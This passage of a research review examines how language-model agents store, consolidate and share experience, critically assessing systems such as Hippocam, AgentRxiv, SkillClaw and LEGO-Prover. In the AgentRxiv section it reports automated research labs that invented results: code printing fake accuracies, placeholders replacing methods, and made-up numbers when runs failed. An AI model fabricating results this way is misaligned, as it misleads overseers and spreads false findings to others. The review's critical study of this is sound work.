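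An agent can retrieve a few records instead of reading them all, but an old record may then rank too low for the agent to see it, even though it still exists. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this functional forgetting. Records are also hard to combine. An agent that needs one step from each of five runs must retrieve all five and work out the connection itself, whereas a good lesson would already contain that connection. Zhang, Lin and colleagues accept that agents will need some form of abstraction in the long run.

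### Evidence that consolidation can work

*Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. It describes Hippocam, an agent that summarises its own history as it works. When the agent finishes part of a task, a model replaces the detailed messages with their outcome and any lessons. Later, the model merges older summaries into more general ones, so experience that the agent doesn't use gradually loses detail. The original messages are kept, and the agent can open a summary to read what it came from.

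The experiment compared Hippocam and ACE with a plain agent, all using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The ScienceWorld figures measure average progress through a task, and the others measure success or accuracy.

| | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | StreamBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain agent | 78.4% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| ACE | 97.8% | 91.9% | 75.0% |
| Hippocam | 97.8% | 81.9% | 81.7% |

Two of these are benchmarks on which Zhang, Lin and colleagues saw lessons decay. Each result comes from a single run, and the comparison doesn't account for Hippocam's extra model calls. ALFWorld is also a weak test of summary quality, because the agent still succeeded 94% of the time when Zeng and colleagues replaced the summaries of older work with an empty placeholder.

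ToolBench, the part of StreamBench in which agents choose among 50 programming interfaces, is a better test. Over 300 tasks, Hippocam scored 78.7% when it summarised older history and 65.7% when it cut that history off. So keeping repeatedly merged summaries was at least better than deleting the older material.

Hippocam also showed no decline over those 300 tasks. Its running accuracy on ToolBench rose from 76.0% at task 150 to 78.7% at task 300, so it got about 81% of the second half right. HiAgent, a system that summarises completed subgoals, stayed at 61.3%, so the later tasks were probably not easier. Hippocam's accuracy rose more on medical diagnosis, where it got nearly 99% of the second half right, but two other memory systems did about as well. The later cases may have been easier, and there is no plain agent's score over the same stretch to check this against.

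### Whether the two sets of results conflict

Part of the disagreement is about what to compare ACE with. Both teams found that its lessons beat no memory on ALFWorld. ACE raised GPT-5.4-mini from 52% to 75% in Zhang, Lin and colleagues' test, a slightly larger gain than the 19 points that Zeng and colleagues found. But Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that plain records did better still. Zeng and colleagues didn't compare ACE with plain records.

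The methods also differ. The ScienceWorld lessons that decayed badly had to fit a few set phrases, such as "X may be necessary to Y", which leave little room for conditions or detail. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran ACE on ScienceWorld with GPT-5.4-mini, its success rate ended only 6 points below its peak. ACE's separate entries may explain the smaller drop, though they didn't prevent the 50-point fall on AppWorld.

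Some of the harm could come from not retrieving lessons selectively. Zhang, Lin and colleagues put the whole memory into every prompt, so an agent looking for a potato also reads the advice about desk lamps. It would avoid many of its mistakes if it retrieved only the lessons for its type of task. An automatic prompt optimiser had a similar effect by telling GPT-5.4 to treat stored strategies as tentative hints, which raised its score with badly decayed lessons from 47.9% to 66.3%. So part of the problem was that the model relied on lessons that didn't apply. But selective retrieval doesn't explain ACE's good results, because ACE also gives the agent its whole playbook. Retrieval also can't recover a detail that every remaining lesson has lost. Hippocam can still recover such details because it keeps the originals. On a test of questions about revised facts, its accuracy fell from 41% to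 27% when it could no longer open summaries.

The length of the stream doesn't fully explain the different results, because Hippocam was still improving on ToolBench at task 300, well after the four self-managing models had peaked. The kind of feedback may matter more. After every StreamBench answer, the agent learned whether it was right and saw the reference answer, so the next summary could correct a bad lesson. In the puzzle experiments, the model also had correct solutions, but the mix of puzzle types kept changing, and a solution to one type doesn't show that a lesson about another has gone wrong.

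## Research agents that read each other's papers: AgentRxiv

A research paper can record a lesson at length, along with the evidence for it. Schmidgall and Moor (2025) built AgentRxiv, a server where automated laboratories post their papers and search for earlier ones. No model merges or rewrites the papers afterwards, so they can't degrade the way repeatedly revised lessons do, but wrong papers can still accumulate.

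### Forty papers on the same 500 problems

Each laboratory is a group of language-model agents with roles such as PhD student, engineer and professor. Together they read the literature, plan an experiment, write and run the code, and write a paper. Every laboratory had to use better prompting to raise the accuracy of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The agents ran on OpenAI's o3-mini.

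Before each study, a laboratory read five papers from the public preprint server arXiv and five from AgentRxiv. The later methods visibly built on earlier ones. For example, PCC+ was an improved version of "Progressive Confidence Cascade".

The best method from the lone laboratory was Simultaneous Divergence Averaging (SDA). It prompts GPT-4o mini for two solutions, one with little randomness and one with more, and a confidence score for each. If the two texts are similar enough, SDA uses the answer with the higher score. Otherwise, it prompts the model again to reconcile them. The plain baseline makes only one attempt, so some of SDA's advantage may come from the extra computation. Schmidgall and Moor note that SDA resembles self-consistency, an older technique that samples several solutions and takes the most common answer, but they don't compare the two using equal amounts of computation.

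### Reading old papers mattered more than adding laboratories

| | Papers written | Best accuracy on MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini with a plain prompt | – | 70.2% |
| Lone laboratory without its past papers | 40 | 73.8% |
| Lone laboratory with its past papers | 40 | 78.2% |
| Three more lone laboratories | 40 each | 77.4% on average |
| Three laboratories sharing papers | 40 each | 79.8% at best, 78.7% on average |

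When the laboratory couldn't read its own earlier papers, its accuracy stopped improving at 73.4–73.8% after about ten papers. Access to past work therefore added 4.4 points, or 22 more correct answers out of 500.

Sharing between laboratories added much less. The three laboratories that shared papers averaged 1.3 points more than the three additional ones that worked alone, a difference of six or seven questions. (The paper reports this advantage as 3.4%, but its own averages differ by only 1.7% in relative terms.) Including the first lone run raises the lone average to 77.6% and shrinks the gap to 1.1 points. There was also only one sharing group, and its members read each other's papers, so their three scores aren't independent.

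Comparing three laboratories that share papers with three that work alone is a fair test of what a laboratory gains by joining a group, because the two sets cost about the same to run. The other fair test would have one laboratory write all 120 papers, but Schmidgall and Moor didn't run it. They compare the group's cost of $279.6 with the first lone laboratory's $92.0. The group cost about three times as much and scored at most 1.6 points higher.

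The group passed 76.2% "after only seven papers", while the lone laboratory needed 23. The paper doesn't specify whether the seven are per laboratory or in total, but they are probably per laboratory, because the plot's axis labels stop at 30 although the group wrote 120 papers. In that case, the group had written about 21 papers when it passed 76.2%, almost as many as the lone laboratory. At the reported average speeds, the group would have taken about nine and a half hours to reach that point and the lone laboratory about 29. Pooling would then have saved time but almost no work, as in the shared ExpeL experiment.

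Schmidgall and Moor describe the parallel arrangement as computationally less efficient, because laboratories sometimes ran overlapping experiments. That description fits better if the seven are a count for each laboratory. If they are a total, the group needed less than a third of the work, which would be a much stronger result.

### How high luck alone could take the curve

The accuracy curve shows the best score reached so far, and the laboratories picked their best methods using the same 500 questions that determine the final score. A laboratory that learns nothing will therefore still appear to improve, because the more methods it tries, the more likely one is to score higher by luck.

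Suppose every method has a true accuracy of 75%. On 500 questions, the standard error of a measured score is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 500) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 points.

If the scores are independent and roughly normal, the best of N scores lies on average a_N standard errors above the mean. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, check a convenient approximation due to the statistician Gunnar Blom, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function:

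a_N ≈ Φ⁻¹((N − 0.375) / (N + 0.25)).

| Methods tried (N) | Expected best, in standard errors above the mean | Expected best score if every method is truly 75% accurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.5 | 78.0% |
| 40 | 2.2 | 79.2% |
| 120 | 2.6 | 80.0% |

This calculation assumes no learning beyond the first 75% method, yet it gives scores slightly higher than both headline results, 78.2% after 40 papers and 79.8% after 120. It also predicts that a group with 120 tries will beat a laboratory with 40 by 0.8 points, half of the observed gap.

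However, the calculation exaggerates the role of luck, because all the methods are tested on the same questions. GPT-4o mini probably gets many of them right and many others wrong whatever the prompt, and those questions don't add noise when comparing methods. If it always solved 350 of the 500, never solved 100, and had an even chance on each of the other 50, its average would still be 75%, but the standard deviation across repeated tests would be only √(50 × 0.25) / 500, or 0.7 points. The best of 40 tries would then be about 1.5 points above the mean instead of 4.2. Many of the experiments also failed outright, so each laboratory had fewer than 40 real tries.

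Even with fixed questions, a prompt may happen to suit these 500 problems better than other problems of the same kind, and rerunning it on the same set won't reveal that.

The laboratory without access to its papers is a partial control, because it had the same chance to pick its luckiest method from 40. It got only 73.8%. Using the full standard error, the best of 40 methods no better than the 70.2% baseline would score about 74.6% by luck alone, so this laboratory may have learned nothing. That much luck wouldn't raise the score from 70.2% to 78.2%, and the three repeat runs averaged 77.4%, so the first result wasn't a fluke. Reading past papers very likely helped on these questions. But a laboratory that builds on its own papers can also pass along tricks that work only on these questions, which the control can't detect.

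### SDA on other benchmarks

Schmidgall and Moor then tested SDA on MedQA (medical licensing questions), MMLU-Pro (reasoning questions from 14 fields) and GPQA (graduate-level science), first with GPT-4o mini and then with five models.

| | MATH-500 | MedQA | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini, plain prompt | 70.2% | 74.9% | 63.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, SDA | 78.2% | 81.6% | 70.8% | 38.9% |
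| Average of five models, plain prompt | 82.3% | 79.6% | 74.0% | 52.2% |
| Average of five models, SDA | 83.3% | 85.6% | 77.6% | 51.6% |

The gains on MedQA and MMLU-Pro are good evidence that SDA isn't just fitted to 500 mathematics problems. But with all five models, the MATH-500 score rises by only one point, and the GPQA score falls slightly.

The two sets of figures also don't quite agree. Averaged over the four benchmarks, GPT-4o mini with a plain prompt scores about 61% in the first set and 64.5% in the second, and SDA's advantage drops from 6.2 points to 3.8. The baseline differs between the two sets by about 3.5 points, nearly as much as SDA's gain in the second.

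SDA came from the laboratory that worked alone. Schmidgall and Moor report no transfer test for the sharing group's 79.8% method or for the best method found without access to past papers, so we can't tell from the transfer results whether sharing produces findings that generalise better.

### Papers with invented results

Some of the papers reported results that the experiments hadn't produced. When code crashed, an automatic repair step sometimes replaced the core of the method with a placeholder, or wrote code that printed random but realistic accuracies. In other cases the experiment ran out of attempts and the laboratory made up numbers for the paper. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that their scoring of drafts encouraged this, since drafts that claim higher accuracy probably get better reviews.

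The researchers checked the code and output by hand before reporting any accuracy, so the plotted scores should be real. But they describe this as a check on the scores they report, not on the papers uploaded to the server. Agents may have read invented findings in earlier papers and tried to build on them, and a shared server would spread those findings to every laboratory. The experiment doesn't measure how often this happened. The laboratories might have gained more from sharing if the server had accepted only verified papers.

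### Sharing against the best of many independent agents

Most later experiments replace papers with a forum, a log or a folder of code, and use tasks where a program scores every attempt, so results are harder to fabricate. The better experiments also compare a team that shares with the best of an equal number of independent agents, so that both sides have the same number of chances to get a lucky result.

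In *CORAL*, Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave four Claude Opus 4.6 agents a common folder of scored attempts, notes and skills. The team beat the best of four independent agents on all three tasks. On one of them, speeding up a program for a simulated processor, 36% of the team's attempts started from another agent's version. Those attempts set a new best 17% of the time, compared with 9% for all attempts, although agents presumably chose promising versions to start from. A lone agent did worse when it couldn't write notes or skills: its final program took 1,601 processor cycles instead of 1,350. That agrees with AgentRxiv's finding that a laboratory benefits from its own past work.

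*AIRA_2* (2026) doesn't separate that benefit from the benefit of sharing. It concludes that running agents in parallel without shared state wastes attempts, but the agents it tested without shared state wrote every solution from scratch, so they lacked their own earlier work as well as everyone else's.

In Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), *AutoScientists*, nine agents with a shared record of experiments did better than independent agents on all four tasks, but the margin varied widely. They scored 0.924 against 0.435 on a cell-communication task, and 0.867 against 0.853 on predicting whether a drug blocks hERG, a heart channel. On the hERG task, teams that kept the shared record but lost one other feature, such as the agents that analysed results, scored 0.738 to 0.819, below the independent agents. The results have no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise.

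*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) ran more trials, testing Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version of the puzzle benchmark, which newer models solve easily.

| Agents | Best of that many independent agents | Sharing team | Independent agents needed to match the team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

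A team of three performed as well as 4.3 times as many independent agents, and a team of five as well as 6.6 times as many. Park and colleagues suggest from this that the gains compound with scale, but the solve rate doesn't accelerate. It starts under 1% for a single agent, rises by about two percentage points per added agent up to three agents, and then by 1.7 per added agent up to five. The multiplier grows because independent agents keep failing at the same games. In one game, none of 64 lone attempts succeeded, while teams of five solved it 65% of the time. All the five-agent successes came from four of the 25 games.

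The teams needed enough time to make up for the effort of coordinating. In two games where sharing had helped, Park and colleagues split one agent's usual number of moves among five sharing agents, and the team did worse than the single agent. On a research task, compressing a program that recognises handwritten digits, a team of four trailed the independent agents for about the first hour. After 96 hours, the team's program was 1,957 bytes, while the best of the four independent agents had reached 3,160 bytes. This result comes from a single team. A team of two did no better than two separate attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where agents may have no reliable way to tell which of two partial solutions is better.

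### When shared findings hold agents back

Sharing alone can make agents' results worse. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AReaL-RSI*, had teams of agents write fast code for graphics processors. Across seven comparisons, code from agents that shared findings and had specialised roles took 1.9% to 27.5% less time to run than code from independent agents, and 1.3% to 33.9% less than code from agents that only shared. These ranges imply that sharing alone made the code about 10% slower than independent work in at least one comparison and very slightly faster in at least one other. Zhou and colleagues warn that a finding may hold only under the conditions in which an agent tested it, and that broad sharing can lead all the agents to explore the same ideas.

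Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* that sharing didn't prevent a plateau. A team of four agents that shared experience beat four independent agents by 13% on one optimisation task and did slightly worse on another. In both groups, agents made smaller and smaller changes as their history grew. The researchers then gave 30 more proposals to each agent that had stalled on a programming contest.

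| Setup | Gain with the full history | Gain after keeping only the best program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Four independent agents | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Four sharing agents | 1.4% | 9.2% |

The sharing team's 9.2% is an average of three repeats with a standard deviation of 6.9 points, so its lead over the independent agents is uncertain. Still, discarding the history helped in all three setups and cut the cost by more than a third.

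This result can be reconciled with AgentRxiv, where a laboratory without its past papers stalled. That laboratory lost its best method along with everything else and had to start over with each paper, while Tan and colleagues let their agents keep the best program. Perhaps most of what is worth keeping is in the best result, at least when later work can build directly on it. Tan and colleagues' resets also cleared each agent's conversation, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from the stored candidates.

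Wang and colleagues gave agents running Qwen3.8-27B a shared forum and up to 12 hours to work on tasks such as formal proofs and code for graphics processors. A team of ten beat the best of ten independent agents on 8 of 12 tasks. When 100 agents were divided into ten teams, the best team beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12. The largest gain was on a formal proof task, where the team scored 54.8 and the best independent agent scored 19.0.

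But on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it, putting all 100 agents on one forum worked less well than keeping ten separate forums. The single team's score fell on every task between 64 and 100 agents. On a geophysics task, the single team scored 27.5, the best of 100 independent agents scored 33.1, and the best of ten small teams scored 34.6. Agents often copied the current leader. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads a good idea quickly, but a hundred agents may end up refining the same one.

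This reversal is less certain because each 100-agent team was run only once or twice, and because the forum's index showed those agents only the newest posts and any they hadn't read, while smaller teams saw everything. Comparing ten small teams with one large team also favours the small teams, even if sharing works equally well in both, because they get ten chances at a lucky result instead of one. That bias doesn't affect the drop from 64 to 100 agents, which compares single teams.

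The benefit of small teams also depended on the model. With the stronger DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams of ten still did better than independent agents on three of eight tasks and tied them on three, but independent agents were slightly ahead on the formal proofs. On the remaining task, an attack on a web browser, independent agents led until both groups reached the maximum score.

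## Shared skill libraries: SkillClaw and the question of reuse

All the research agents described above worked on a common problem. Agents that serve different people do different jobs, but they often meet the same obstacles, such as a missing file or a failed login. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Alibaba that turns these agents' experiences into one shared library of skills.

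### A library that changes overnight

During the day, eight simulated users gave tasks to their own agents. Each agent saw the names and descriptions of the skills in the shared library and could load the full instructions for any that looked useful. The system recorded every session, including tool calls and error messages, because a wrong argument in a tool call or a skipped check often doesn't show in the final answer.

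At night, the system grouped the sessions by the skills they had used. A model compared each skill's successful sessions with its failed ones, then edited the skill, wrote a new one or changed nothing. It was told to keep whatever the successful sessions had relied on. It also read the sessions that had used no skill, to see whether one was missing.

A validator then ran some of the day's tasks with the old and new versions of a skill, and a model compared the outcomes. If the new version did better, every user's agent received it the next morning. Otherwise the system kept it on file without deploying it. The same model, Qwen3-Max, did the users' tasks, edited the skills and judged the results.

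In one example, the agent had to go through a user's Slack messages and list what the user needed to do. At first it fetched every message and found the right port for the messaging service by trial and error. The evolved skill includes the port and an instruction to scan the previews first, then open only the messages that look relevant.

The tasks came from *WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 60 long tasks in six categories, from arranging meetings by email to dubbing a video. Ma and colleagues report results for four of the categories.

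| Category (number of tasks) | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social Interaction (6) | 54.01% | 60.34% | 60.34% | 60.34% | 60.34% | 60.34% |
| Search and Retrieval (11) | 22.73% | 30.00% | 30.00% | 34.55% | 34.55% | 34.55% |
| Creative Synthesis (11) | 11.57% | 21.80% | 21.80% | 21.80% | 21.80% | 21.80% |
| Safety and Alignment (10) | 24.00% | 24.00% | 24.00% | 24.00% | 32.00% | 32.00% |

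### Why the scores never fall

The Social Interaction score was exactly 60.34% five days in a row. Scores would have varied at least slightly if agents had attempted the tasks afresh each day, so the table evidently shows the best result so far, as AgentRxiv's curve does.

Ma and colleagues argue that the deployed library "does not degrade over time" because the validator admits only improvements. That would be true if the validator never made mistakes, but a useless or harmful skill can be admitted because it scored higher in one noisy comparison. A table that reports only the best score so far wouldn't show the damage.

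The gains are also smaller than they sound. Creative Synthesis improved by 88% in relative terms, but from a very low start. The tasks give partial credit, and the six-day gains equal about 0.4 of a task in Social Interaction, 1.3 in Search and Retrieval, 1.1 in Creative Synthesis and 0.8 in Safety and Alignment.

There were no held-out tasks either, so the same benchmark tasks supplied the experience, the validation and the score. In Social Interaction, the validator accepted only one skill change, a rewrite of "03_task6", a skill for summarising Slack messages from several departments. The sixth Social Interaction task in WildClawBench is to write this kind of cross-department update. A 38-point rise on that task, with no change on the other five, would account for the category's whole gain.

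### Two rises without a new skill

The nightly logs list what the model proposed and what the validator decided. Set against the daytime scores, they give an odd picture.

| Rise in the score | What happened the night before |
| --- | --- |
| Social Interaction, day 2: +6.33 | Accepted a rewritten skill for summarising messages |
| Search and Retrieval, day 2: +7.27 | Accepted a skill for checking that a file exists before opening it |
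| Creative Synthesis, day 2: +10.23 | Accepted a skill for checking input files and folders |
| Search and Retrieval, day 4: +4.55 | No new skill: a retest of the same library scored higher |
| Safety and Alignment, day 5: +8.00 | No new skill: a retest of the same library scored higher |

In Safety and Alignment, the validator accepted skill updates on each of the first three nights, most of them about handling failed uploads to a code repository, but the score stayed at 24%. The category's entire reported gain came after the fourth night, when nothing in the library changed.

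The logs contain five such retests. The two that scored higher count as "accepted" and raised the reported score, while the three in Social Interaction count as "rejected" and left it unchanged. The reported score can therefore rise by chance but not fall. By the approximation used above for AgentRxiv, the best of six measurements averages about 1.3 standard errors above the true score. If the standard error is 3 points, a library that never changed would seem to gain almost 4 points in six days.

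WildClawBench gives some idea of the noise between runs. Ding and colleagues ran four other models three times each and report standard deviations of 0.9 to 4.9 points in Search and Retrieval, so a rise of 4.55 points is unremarkable. In Safety and Alignment the standard deviations were only 0.6 to 2.3 points, so a rise of 8 points would be unusual.

But those figures may be too low. Ding and colleagues report a Social Interaction score of 64.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, with a standard deviation of 1.0, yet the six scores they list from one of its runs average 80.4%. In that run, every Safety and Alignment task scored either 0 or 100, so a different result on one task would have moved the category's score by ten points.

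It's also possible that the repository skills did help and that the earlier measurements missed it. One reading per night can't settle this.

The three rises on day 2 are more likely to be real, since each followed a change to the library and two are fairly large. But they don't amount to compounding. After the first night, the model proposed skill changes 15 more times across the four categories. The validator accepted two, both in Safety and Alignment, and neither raised the score.

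### What the users gained from each other

None of this shows that combining eight people's sessions helped. Ma and colleagues had no arm in which each user's agent learned only from its own work. They compared later days with day 1, when the agents had the initial skills.

SkillClaw's smaller controlled test has the same gap. After one night of skill changes, the average score on three specially written queries rose from 30.4% to 72.5%. Most of the gain came from two queries. One of them, saving a report, went from 28.3% to 100% once a skill supplied missing details such as where the file should go. This is a convincing use for a skill, because the agent can't work out a local convention by reasoning. But one user's failed attempt could have been enough to discover the convention.

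*FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) did include agents that learn alone. Each of its three agents writes skill changes from its own runs and sends only those changes to a server, so the users' records stay private. A model on the server selects the changes that would suit each of the other agents and rewrites them if necessary. Across 20 families of tasks, sharing raised the success rate by up to 44.4% over learning alone. Giving each agent its own version of the library worked better than giving them all the same one, by 12.2% on average.

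The "up to" figure is the best case. Each agent also gets the same number of runs whether or not it shares, so the sharing group has three times as much experience to draw on. The sharing agents get an extra model that tracks their weaknesses and plans their next skills. A fairer control would give a lone agent the same help revising its own skills. Without that control, some of the gain could come from better editing rather than from sharing.

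Other people's skills can also hurt an agent's performance. Ding and colleagues gave agents the three most downloaded skills for each WildClawBench category. GPT-5.4's overall score rose from 50.3% to 55.5%, but its Social Interaction score fell from 87.6% to 39.1%. MiMo V2 Pro's Social Interaction score rose by 25.1 points. That category has only six tasks, so chance could explain part of both changes.

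### Adding skills and removing them

SELM, a system that also retires skills, offers a closer look at what growth does to a library. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, keep two numbers for each skill. Confidence goes up or down by one when a model upvotes or downvotes the skill after reading recent runs. Utility, u, is a moving average of the agent's scores on tasks where it retrieved the skill. If the latest average score is r, the new utility is

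0.6u + 0.4r.

For each task, the agent reads three skills, which the system ranks by relevance and utility. If a skill's confidence falls to zero or its utility drops below 0.05, the system moves it to a "graveyard", and no new skill may take its name. The system also tests each changed library on a separate selection set and keeps it only if it scores higher.

In one experiment, Qwen3-30B-A3B edited spreadsheets while SELM developed its library over two epochs, or passes through the training tasks.

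| | Changes | Active skills | Accuracy on the selection set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | – | 5 | 17.5% |
| After epoch 1 | 5 added, 3 downvoted | 10 | 17.5% |
| After epoch 2 | 2 added, 4 downvoted | 11 | 30.0% |

Accuracy did not improve when the number of skills doubled. Oddly, the system still kept the new skills, even though it was supposed to keep them only if they improved the library. Perhaps the test also counted partial credit. Accuracy later rose by 12.5 points in an epoch with fewer additions and more downvotes, and Hu and colleagues conclude that a library doesn't improve simply by growing.

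The first epoch supports that conclusion, but the second doesn't show that the downvotes caused the rise. Confidence doesn't affect the ranking, so a downvote changes what the agent reads only when it removes a skill. Adding two skills to the existing ten should have made twelve, but eleven were active, so apparently only one had been removed by then. The two new skills or the updated utilities could just as well explain the improvement. The scores are also consistent with 7 and 12 correct answers out of 40, so the whole rise may come from five tasks.

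After a final round of changes, the agent scored 36.4% on held-out tasks with the library and 30.0% without skills. In ablations with Claude Opus 4.6, the full system scored 56.5% on spreadsheets and 50.4% without the graveyard. Without the test on the selection set, it scored 42.5%, slightly below the 44.3% that Claude reached with no skills, so skills helped on these tasks only when the system tested them first.

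### Practising the same desktop tasks

In *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (September 2026), Hu, Liang and Zhu ran another control that SkillClaw lacks, an agent whose library stays empty throughout. They studied one agent at a time, so their experiment tests accumulated skills, not pooling.

The agent operates Linux applications by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. It repeated a fixed set of tasks in each application 20 to 40 times. After each pass, a separate model, Kimi K2.5, read the runs and the automatic evaluator's feedback, then created, edited or deleted skills. In both arms the library was empty for the first five passes.

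| Application (tasks) | Score with an empty library | Score with a growing library | Difference | Difference in the first five passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GIMP (26) | 74.4% | 80.2% | +5.7 | −4.0 |
| VLC (17) | 45.4% | 64.0% | +18.6 | +4.7 |
| Writer (23) | 52.0% | 63.9% | +11.8 | +9.1 |
| Thunderbird (15) | 62.3% | 74.7% | +12.4 | −6.7 |

The last column shows the gap between the arms before either had any skills, so those differences must come from chance or from some unintended difference in the setup. In Writer, the growing-library arm was already 9.1 points ahead, which accounts for most of its later lead. Averaged over the four applications, though, the gap grew from 0.8 to 12.1 points once skills became available. With only one run per arm in each application, the exact figures are uncertain, but the skills very probably helped.

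Unlike SkillClaw's scores, these could fall, and they rose and dropped from pass to pass. In GIMP, the curves for the two arms crossed repeatedly. Because the tasks never changed, the gains show the value of practice on familiar tasks and may not carry over to new ones.

In GIMP, an image editor, the final library held 27 skills for 26 tasks, and the agent called at least one skill in 82.4% of its valid runs. Of those calls, 56.7% fetched a skill that came from the same task and 43.3% fetched one from another task. The records don't show whether the agent followed the skills from other tasks or benefited from them.

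One task, making an image's background transparent, led to three skills. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly edited one of them, but the agent succeeded in only 2 of 35 attempts at the task. Hu and colleagues suspect that the agent couldn't carry out the steps, perhaps because it misjudged where to click. If so, rewording the instructions wouldn't have fixed the problem.

### Fifteen functions and three reuses

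An agent can improve after acquiring a library without the library being the reason. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, looked for signs of actual reuse in two earlier systems for mathematics, TroVE and LEGO-Prover. Both had reported higher accuracy and credited it to a growing library. (Voyager's programs, by contrast, could call earlier ones.)

TroVE answers each mathematics question by writing 15 short Python programs. In five it doesn't use the library, in five it creates a new function for the library, and in five it tries to use an existing function. It then takes the most common answer.

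When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran TroVE on 3,201 questions, its final libraries contained just 15 functions. In correct solutions, the agent reused two of them, a test for perfect squares once and a test for primes twice.

The researchers then stopped TroVE from reading its library but kept the total at 15 programs, with eight written directly and seven that created a function. They tested this on four of the seven subjects, and accuracy rose in three and fell slightly in the fourth. TroVE's advantage therefore had to come from something other than reading its library, and the obvious candidate was voting over many attempts.

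*A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this by giving the baseline, a model without a library, as many attempts as TroVE. In the original comparison, TroVE scored 20% and the baseline scored 12%, but the baseline seems to have had far fewer attempts. With 15 attempts, the baseline scored 24%, while TroVE scored 22% in the rerun.

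They also found a mistake in TroVE's code that had lowered its score. The program picked one answer from each group of five and then voted among those three, instead of voting among all 15. Fixing the mistake raised TroVE to 25%, but its remaining one-point lead was not statistically significant.

### Lemmas that helped once

LEGO-Prover writes proofs for Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. Its library consists of lemmas, small proved statements that could be used in larger proofs. One part of the system attempts theorems while another proves new lemmas and tries to make old ones more general. Isabelle checks the lemmas too, so false lemmas can't explain a disappointing result.

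The system had learned more than 20,000 lemmas. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found in the published logs that 1,233 of them appeared in the prompts that led to successful proofs, and that only one appeared word for word in two different proofs.

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si repeated the test with newer models in *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025). GPT-4o mini produced 189 successful proofs over three runs, and no lemma appeared verbatim in more than one proof. Only one lemma's name appeared in two proofs, and one of those uses was in a faulty step that an automatic repair had replaced.

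The model used lemmas from its prompt. A supplied lemma appeared word for word in 13 of the 189 proofs, and by name in 47. But the lemmas were too specific to help with a second theorem.

Breaking a hard theorem into lemmas might still be worthwhile even if the lemmas are never reused, so the 2025 audit also compared costs. Its baseline asks the model for a proof directly and tries again if Isabelle rejects it. One LEGO-Prover attempt cost about 6 times as much as a baseline attempt with the GPT-4o models, and 14 times as much with o3-mini.

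| Model (share of the test theorems) | Baseline | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini (all) | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o (20%) | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini (10%) | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

LEGO-Prover looks better than the baseline for two of the three models when both get the same number of attempts, but its lead disappears when both get the same budget. Although the smaller samples are noisy, the GPT-4o mini result covers the whole test set, and the baseline was ahead with that model in both comparisons.

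### Whether an entry can help without being copied

LEGO-Prover had already offered a reply to the first of these findings. It states that many of the stored lemmas can't be reused directly but are "very helpful as reference examples". Similarly, an agent might read a skill for heating a potato and write its own steps for warming soup, and a search for exact copies would miss that reuse.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tried to measure reuse by how much of a lemma appears in a proof. If a lemma has N words, and d of them must be deleted or replaced before the rest can be found in the proof in the same order, the score is 1 − d/N. A ten-word lemma that needs two changes scores 0.8. Extra words in the proof don't lower the score.

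By this measure, proofs resembled the lemmas in the model's prompt more closely than they resembled other lemmas from the same library, so the model was using lemmas indirectly, by adapting what it read. But the difference vanished when the researchers counted only lemmas that resembled at least two proofs, so they detected no indirect reuse.

Comparing words can still miss a lemma that gives the model an idea it then expresses differently. The ablations deal with this better because they block every way an entry could help. In the 2024 audit, the researchers gave each theorem its own library, so no lemma could pass from one theorem to another. LEGO-Prover solved only one theorem fewer. But the test used only 12 theorems and two trials, and a library shared among so few theorems has little to offer. TroVE's ablation is stronger evidence because it covered far more questions and the model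 never saw a stored function.

The equal-cost comparison also includes every kind of help, but it assigns the full cost of building the library to one set of theorems. A company that used the same library for years could spread that cost over many more tasks. That would be worthwhile only if later tasks reused what earlier ones stored, and the audits did not find such reuse.

Mathematics may be a poor place to look for reuse. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions used to test TroVE are too varied, and that Python's standard packages already cover what they share. ALFWorld's household tasks are much more alike, and there the content of the store mattered, since ExpeL did worse with random trajectories than with relevant ones.

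The objection about extra attempts doesn't apply to every skill library. In the desktop experiment, both arms made one attempt per task in each pass, and every attempt counted towards the average, so extra attempts can't explain the gap. The objection is stronger against SkillClaw, because its validator gets further attempts at the same tasks every night and keeps the best score. Ma and colleagues also don't report how often the agents loaded the skills the validator accepted.

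## Agent teams with shared memory compared with private memory

In the SkillClaw experiment, each user's agent did whole tasks. In a team, agents divide one task, so one may write a program while another tests it. What the tester learns may not help the programmer, which is a reason to keep their memories separate.

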